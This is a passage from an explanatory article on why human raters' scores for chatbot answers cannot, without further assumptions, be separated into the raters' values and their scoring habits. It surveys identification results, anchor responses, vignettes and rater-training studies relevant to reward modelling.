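- The person's only goal is to do exactly what π prescribes, so they never make a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid everything π prescribes and always does the worst thing by their own standards.

A sensible explanation has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the person's policy, π, doesn't contain this information, so the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way, because reversing both takes only one more instruction.

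Part of this argument depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable. Their claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that people change their minds about what is rational. The mirror-image problem does not depend on that conjecture.

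People often agree when they judge others' goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI system would need some of them too.

### Four explanations of the same scores

A rater's feedback strategy g_j corresponds to the planner, and the rater's opinion u_j corresponds to the reward function. In the discussion of pooling, Ben scored the long answer 4, the short answer 10 and the poor answer 7, and at least four explanations fit these scores.

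| Explanation | What Ben wants | How he scores | Answer he would most want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Many strengths and few errors, like everyone else | Reports only the errors | Long |
| Values | As few errors as possible | Reports his opinion accurately | Short |
| No opinion | Nothing in particular | Follows a rule he once learned | None |
| Reversed | The opposite of what everyone else wants | Reports only the errors, as if they bothered him | Poor |

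All four explanations predict the same score for every answer Ben could read, so more of his scores would not help us tell them apart. The last two are far-fetched, but we can rule them out only by making assumptions about people.

The same problem affects the thought experiment of letting raters choose between two finished systems, because that choice is also behaviour. Ben might also choose a system by counting its errors. The test works only if a careful, well-informed choice reflects his values better than a quick score does, which is a reasonable assumption but does not come from the data.

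This ambiguity matters because a developer uses an explanation of Ben's scores to decide what to build, and the explanations in the table support different answers. In physics, such ambiguity can be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, either can be used to make them.

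Some ambiguities are harmless for reward models too. Ana's scores may all be two points low because she is strict or because she is less satisfied with every answer. She ranks the answers in the same order either way, so a developer who wants to know which answer is best does not need to know the reason. The ambiguity matters more for slopes, and Raj's estimates on PRISM do not show whether the slopes reflect values or scale use.

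### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when a person could be using any planner, but researchers rarely need to allow for every possibility. They can specify a known bias in advance and estimate it together with the person's preferences, as earlier studies did for short-sighted planning.

This approach works well for Dev, who scores each answer against the previous one. He gave answer B a 9 when he read the answers in one order and would have given it a 3 in the other. If we assume that an answer's worth does not depend on what the rater read before it, the six-point difference must come from his strategy. A developer can test for such habits by randomizing the order of the answers, their positions on the screen and the layout of the form. Ben's habit is harder to isolate because errors are part of the answer, and a person can reasonably care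 about them.

Similarities between raters provide further evidence. Suppose 100 raters each score 1,000 answers. Describing every rater's opinion of every answer separately takes 100,000 numbers, while a model with one shared quality score per answer and an offset and slope per rater takes 1,200. If the smaller model predicts new scores about as well, the raters probably have something in common. But the model would fit equally well if they shared a habit rather than values.

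In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) gives conditions under which simplicity does help. Liang assumes that people's choices come from a small number of preferences, which they sometimes fail to follow. Looking for an explanation with few preferences and few unexplained choices can then recover the true number of preferences. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Liang already assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer. The method would count Ben's rule as a preference if he followed it consistently.

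A developer can also settle for a range of possible answers, which economists call partial identification. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues use people's choices from varying sets of options to put upper and lower bounds on how common each preference ordering is, because the data don't fully determine it.

Such bounds may be enough to tell which answer is better. The long answer about tomatoes has three more strengths and two more errors than the short one, so it is better if an error matters less than 1.5 times as much as a strength. If other evidence shows that raters' true ratio is between 0.5 and 1.2, the long answer is better. If the range is 0.5 to 3, the developer needs more evidence or should leave the pair out of the training data.

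### What each model leaves undetermined

Even after a developer has chosen a form for the raters' strategies, some parameters can change without affecting any prediction. In the model s_ij = a_j·u_i + b_j, for example, one could double every quality u_i and halve every slope a_j. The table lists such changes for the main models.

| Model | Changes that leave the predictions the same | What rules them out |
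|---|---|---|
| An offset and a slope for each rater | Shifting, stretching or reversing the quality scale, with matching changes to offsets and slopes | Two responses of known, different quality |
| Many-facet Rasch model without slopes | Making every response better and every rater stricter by the same amount | An average severity of zero, or one response of known quality |
| Bradley–Terry model | Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt | A reference response with a fixed reward for each prompt |
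| Bradley–Terry model with a β_j for each rater | The same shift, and also doubling every β_j while halving every reward, or reversing all their signs | The same reference response, and one trusted rater whose β_j is set to 1 |
| Dawid–Skene model | Swapping the names of the categories | A few items whose category is known, or the assumption that most raters do better than chance |
| Shared feature weights plus personal deviations | Moving weight from the shared part to everyone's deviations | Deviations that average zero |

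All these remedies require the raters' judgments to be linked, since otherwise each separate group has its own zero point and unit.

Some of the remedies are only conventions. For instance, setting the average severity to zero does not assert that the average rater is right. The choice of sign is not a convention, because a developer who gets it wrong trains the chatbot to produce the worst answers. Developers usually choose the sign by assuming that most raters prefer better responses to worse ones. Few people would dispute this, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

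### Pairwise choices can hide types of rater

Anonymous comparisons may not even show that raters differ. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) models each rater as having personal weights on known features of a response and choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model. If half the raters have certain weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if no rater cared about any of the features.

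Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can distinguish a population with opposing preferences from one with no preference. Suppose three responses differ only in length, with the medium one halfway between the others. In the first population, half the raters like length and half dislike it, with a reward difference of 2 between neighbouring lengths. In the second, no rater cares about length.

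| Population | Each pairwise comparison | Short is best of three | Medium is best | Long is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half dislike it | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Hardly anyone in the first population picks the medium answer, because it is almost nobody's favourite.

The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in economics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. With unlimited raters, one choice from at least three responses per rater is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. Raters only have to name their favourite, not rank the rest. The theorem assumes that:

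- each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model
- the features of every response vary freely over some range that includes zero
- a rater's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses that the rater sees
- extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

The third assumption would be doubtful for a dataset like PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts and could ask about topics they cared about.

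Pairwise choices can still help identify types. The impossibility result applies when each anonymous rater makes only one comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied comparisons by the same known rater can determine that person's weights. But the number required grows with the number of features, and reward models use a great many.

One experiment used simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person chose once from two or three phrases that might describe them. The method then sorted people into types and trained a language model for each type. With three options, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted 58.4% of choices. With two options, the figures were 51.5% and 55.0%. Models trained with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option helped but left most of the gap to those models.

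Even a perfectly recovered distribution of weights across raters would not show why the weights differ. A rater who cares only about errors and one who cares about other things too but reports only errors would make the same choices. A more reliable rater would also appear to have larger weights.

### Repeated judgments and permission to abstain

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three possible explanations for an even split between raters on a single pair of responses. The raters may choose inconsistently, they may consistently disagree with each other, or they may have no preference and choose at random because the form requires a choice. A developer can look for differences between these cases by having the same raters judge the pair again or by letting them decline to choose.

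| Cause of a 50–50 split | Two different raters disagree | A rater's repeated choices disagree | Raters decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They define lasting disagreement, τ, as the variance between raters' average choices when response 1 counts as +1 and response 2 as −1. Two rates of disagreement are enough to calculate it:

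τ = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement between one rater's repeated choices)

If different raters disagree with each other 45% of the time and the same rater contradicts their own earlier choice 25% of the time, τ is 0.4. The share of raters who decline to choose measures how often raters have no preference, so the developer needs both that share and the disagreement rates.

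When raters are anonymous, the uncertainty is large. Suppose 70% of them choose the first response. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the chance of a rater having no preference could be anything from 0 to 60%. If that chance is zero, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. A more sophisticated algorithm cannot narrow these ranges, because all the possibilities produce the same data.

Guaranteeing a reliable classification takes many repeated judgments. If both quantities are 0.1 away from the classification thresholds, the paper's formula requires about 15,000 repeated judgments of a pair to guarantee a 95% chance of classifying it correctly. The formula is conservative, and in the paper's simulations the method worked reliably with no more than 64 repeats, 64 judgments that allowed abstention and 512 ordinary choices. Developers usually collect far fewer judgments than that for one pair, so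 in practice they would have to combine similar pairs.

The method also assumes that the second judgment is independent of the first. If a rater remembered the first choice and repeated it to seem consistent, random error would look like lasting disagreement. Spacing out the repeats and changing the order of the responses should reduce this problem.

Having raters judge the same items more than once separates noise from stable differences between raters, but Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a stable difference may reflect either different values or different rubrics. Ben would repeat his judgments just as reliably if he were reporting his values.

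### Two groups of raters with nothing in common

Suppose one group of raters scores answers D and E, and another scores answers F and G. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the same offset and makes no random errors.

| | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Quality if neither group has an offset | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Quality if group 1 is three points too strict | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
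| Quality if group 1 is two points too strict and group 2 two points too lenient | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

All three explanations fit the data perfectly, but they imply different rankings of D and F. Adding raters to either group would not help, because the data contain no comparison between the groups.

In this example, one answer scored by both groups is enough to link their scales. If a rater from group 2 also gives D a 7, group 2 scores two points higher than group 1. D and E would then score 7 and 5 on group 2's scale, so F is the best answer. Real raters make errors and differ in how much their scores rise with quality, so a developer needs more shared answers, of varying quality. A few raters who score answers from both groups' sets can provide this overlap, so nobody has to score everything.

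Randomly assigning answers to raters can partly replace shared answers, because large random samples have about the same average quality. Shared answers are safer because they don't depend on the samples being comparable.

### Two reviewers of an AI interviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show what happens when a company changes its raters without allowing for their severity. The company used an AI agent to conduct job interviews, and reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches over about five months. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

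Batch explained only 1.4% of the variance in the overall quality index. Adding the reviewers raised this to 16.2%, so scores depended much more on who scored an interview than on when it took place. B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's for interviews from the same batches.

B's arrival therefore concealed an improvement. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but by 0.102 after correction for the reviewers. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, which supports the correction because A's trend does not depend on an estimate of B's severity.

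A single severity number for each reviewer would have been misleading. B was stricter than A on the overall index but reported critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often. B was also 1.40 standard deviations stricter on delays in the conversation, while the two nearly agreed on whether the video had frozen. Zhang and Esposito found that reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether something had happened.

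They recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers, keeping at least one reviewer on every batch, and estimating the differences between reviewers within batches before reporting a trend. In their own data, A and B scored different recordings from each batch, so they had to assume that neither reviewer got harder ones. Having both score some of the same recordings would make that assumption unnecessary.

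Overlap between raters cannot reveal a change that affects all of them. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve. Overlap also doesn't show whether B scored delays harshly out of habit or because B believed they do more harm to candidates.

### Anchor responses and vignettes

Anchor responses help detect changes that all raters share. An anchor is a response whose quality the developer knows or has fixed in advance, and raters score it without knowing it is an anchor. Since the anchors stay the same, a rise in their scores from month to month means the raters' standards have changed.

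Two anchors of different quality can determine a rater's offset and slope. Suppose Chloe, who avoids the ends of the scale, gives a 7 to an anchor worth 9 and a 4 to one worth 3. Her score rises by three points while quality rises by six, so her slope is 0.5, and her offset is 7 − 0.5 × 9 = 2.5. Real raters also make random errors, and averaging those out requires several anchors at each level.

Developers can use anchors that differ in only one respect to measure how raters weight errors and strengths. For example, they could show Ben one answer with and without an extra useful tip, and another with and without an added error. His score would not change for the tip and would drop by three points for the error. The developers could then ask him which version of the first answer he would rather receive. If he chose the one with the tip, his scores would omit something he cares about.

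Someone has to decide how good each anchor response is. The developer can check whether a medical dose or a calculation is correct, but any quality assigned to a joke or an answer about abortion expresses somebody's values. Correcting raters against that quality would treat their disagreement with those values as an error.

Anchoring vignettes can sometimes avoid this problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) applies them to surveys in which people interpret the same question differently. Respondents rate their own situation and those of fictional people described in short vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how people rate them indicate differences in how they use the scale.

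A developer could adapt the method by writing vignettes about users with explicit needs. One vignette might say that Maria needs a quick recipe, has no oven, and receives a recipe that requires one. Raters would rate how helpful that answer was to Maria, then how helpful another answer was to themselves. Their own tastes should affect the first rating less because the vignette specifies what Maria wants.

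| | Vignette 1 (poor) | Vignette 2 (fair) | Vignette 3 (good) | Rater's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Lenient rater | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Both raters give their own answer a 5. The strict rater places it between the fair and good vignettes, and the lenient rater places it between the poor and fair ones. The strict rater is therefore more satisfied, a difference of opinion that doesn't show in the equal scores.

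The method assumes that raters use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes, and that they all understand each vignette to describe the same level of helpfulness. The second assumption fails if a rater thinks Maria should have wanted something healthier. Vignettes also take time to write and read, so using them on a sample to estimate raters' habits is more practical than including them with every judgment.

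### Rubrics and training

Developers can also try to make raters more consistent with one another before collecting data, by giving them a rubric, worked examples or training. Researchers who study job performance ratings have looked most closely at frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn what each level of performance looks like, practise on examples, and find out how their scores differ from the intended ones.

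The evidence for this training is mostly favourable. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 analysis and concluded that the training improves accuracy. *Frame of reference rater training issues* found that the improvement could still be present two weeks later. But in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training before they judged trainees' stitching and knot-tying, and found no significant effect, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit.

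In AI annotation, raters still differ widely when they are given written standards and examples. The specialists who judged Chinese paintings used the scale very differently even with reference paintings in view, and so did OpenAI's trained summary raters. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers also shared a detailed rubric. Their results suggest replacing questions of degree with questions about events where possible, for example, asking whether a pause lasted more than three seconds instead of whether it was too long.

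Rubrics can also affect some raters much more than others. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four language models score AI-generated treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients. The models scored the same recommendations with and without a rubric written for each patient.

The average scores for the seven questions all fell between 74 and 78 out of 100 without the rubric, but ranged from 27 to 66 with it. The rubric lowered one model's average score by 22.30 points and another's by 45.72.

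Adding the rubric did not consistently bring the raters' scores closer together. Without it, Gemma-4 scored 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen-3.5. With it, this lead shrank to almost nothing or reversed on all seven questions, but the difference between GLM-5 and Qwen-3.5 grew on every question. A severity estimate from one protocol therefore can't correct scores from another.

Some recommendations came from models that had reference documents, and these were meant to be better than the rest. Their lead in the raters' scores was 1.76 to 5.10 times as large with the rubric as without it. Baek and colleagues attribute this to a match between the rubric's criteria and what the documents helped the models to include, so the larger lead is not independent evidence that the raters recognized medically better recommendations. The scoring format also differed, because raters gave each required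 element 0, 1 or 2 points and these were added up with the rubric, but gave one overall score without it. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the rubric's content from that of the format.

### What training may erase

Research on frame-of-reference training usually defines accuracy as closeness to experts' scores, so a rater who gives up a considered opinion for the experts' view counts as more accurate. Higher agreement after training could therefore mean that raters have lost a scoring habit, changed their minds, or learned to hide a disagreement.

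In the driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training shifted people's choices without doing any harm, because the researchers had supplied the values. Training a chatbot's raters in the same way could replace their values with the developer's.

That is acceptable if the raters' job is to apply the developer's own standard. If they represent the public, the developer should only train them to use the scale, for instance by explaining that a 5 means "acceptable", and let them decide what makes an answer acceptable. This line is hard to draw, because a worked example of an acceptable answer also shows which faults the developer will forgive.

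As a precaution, the developer can collect some judgments before training the raters, and ask them before and after training which of two finished systems they would choose. If training changes their scores but not their choice of system, it has probably removed a strategy. If it changes both, it may have changed their values or taught them facts they had missed. The earlier judgments matter most for someone like the rater who is harsher on medical answers. Training could bring her scores into line with everyone else's, and if she was a nurse who had noticed real dangers, the developer would have no record of them without those judgments.
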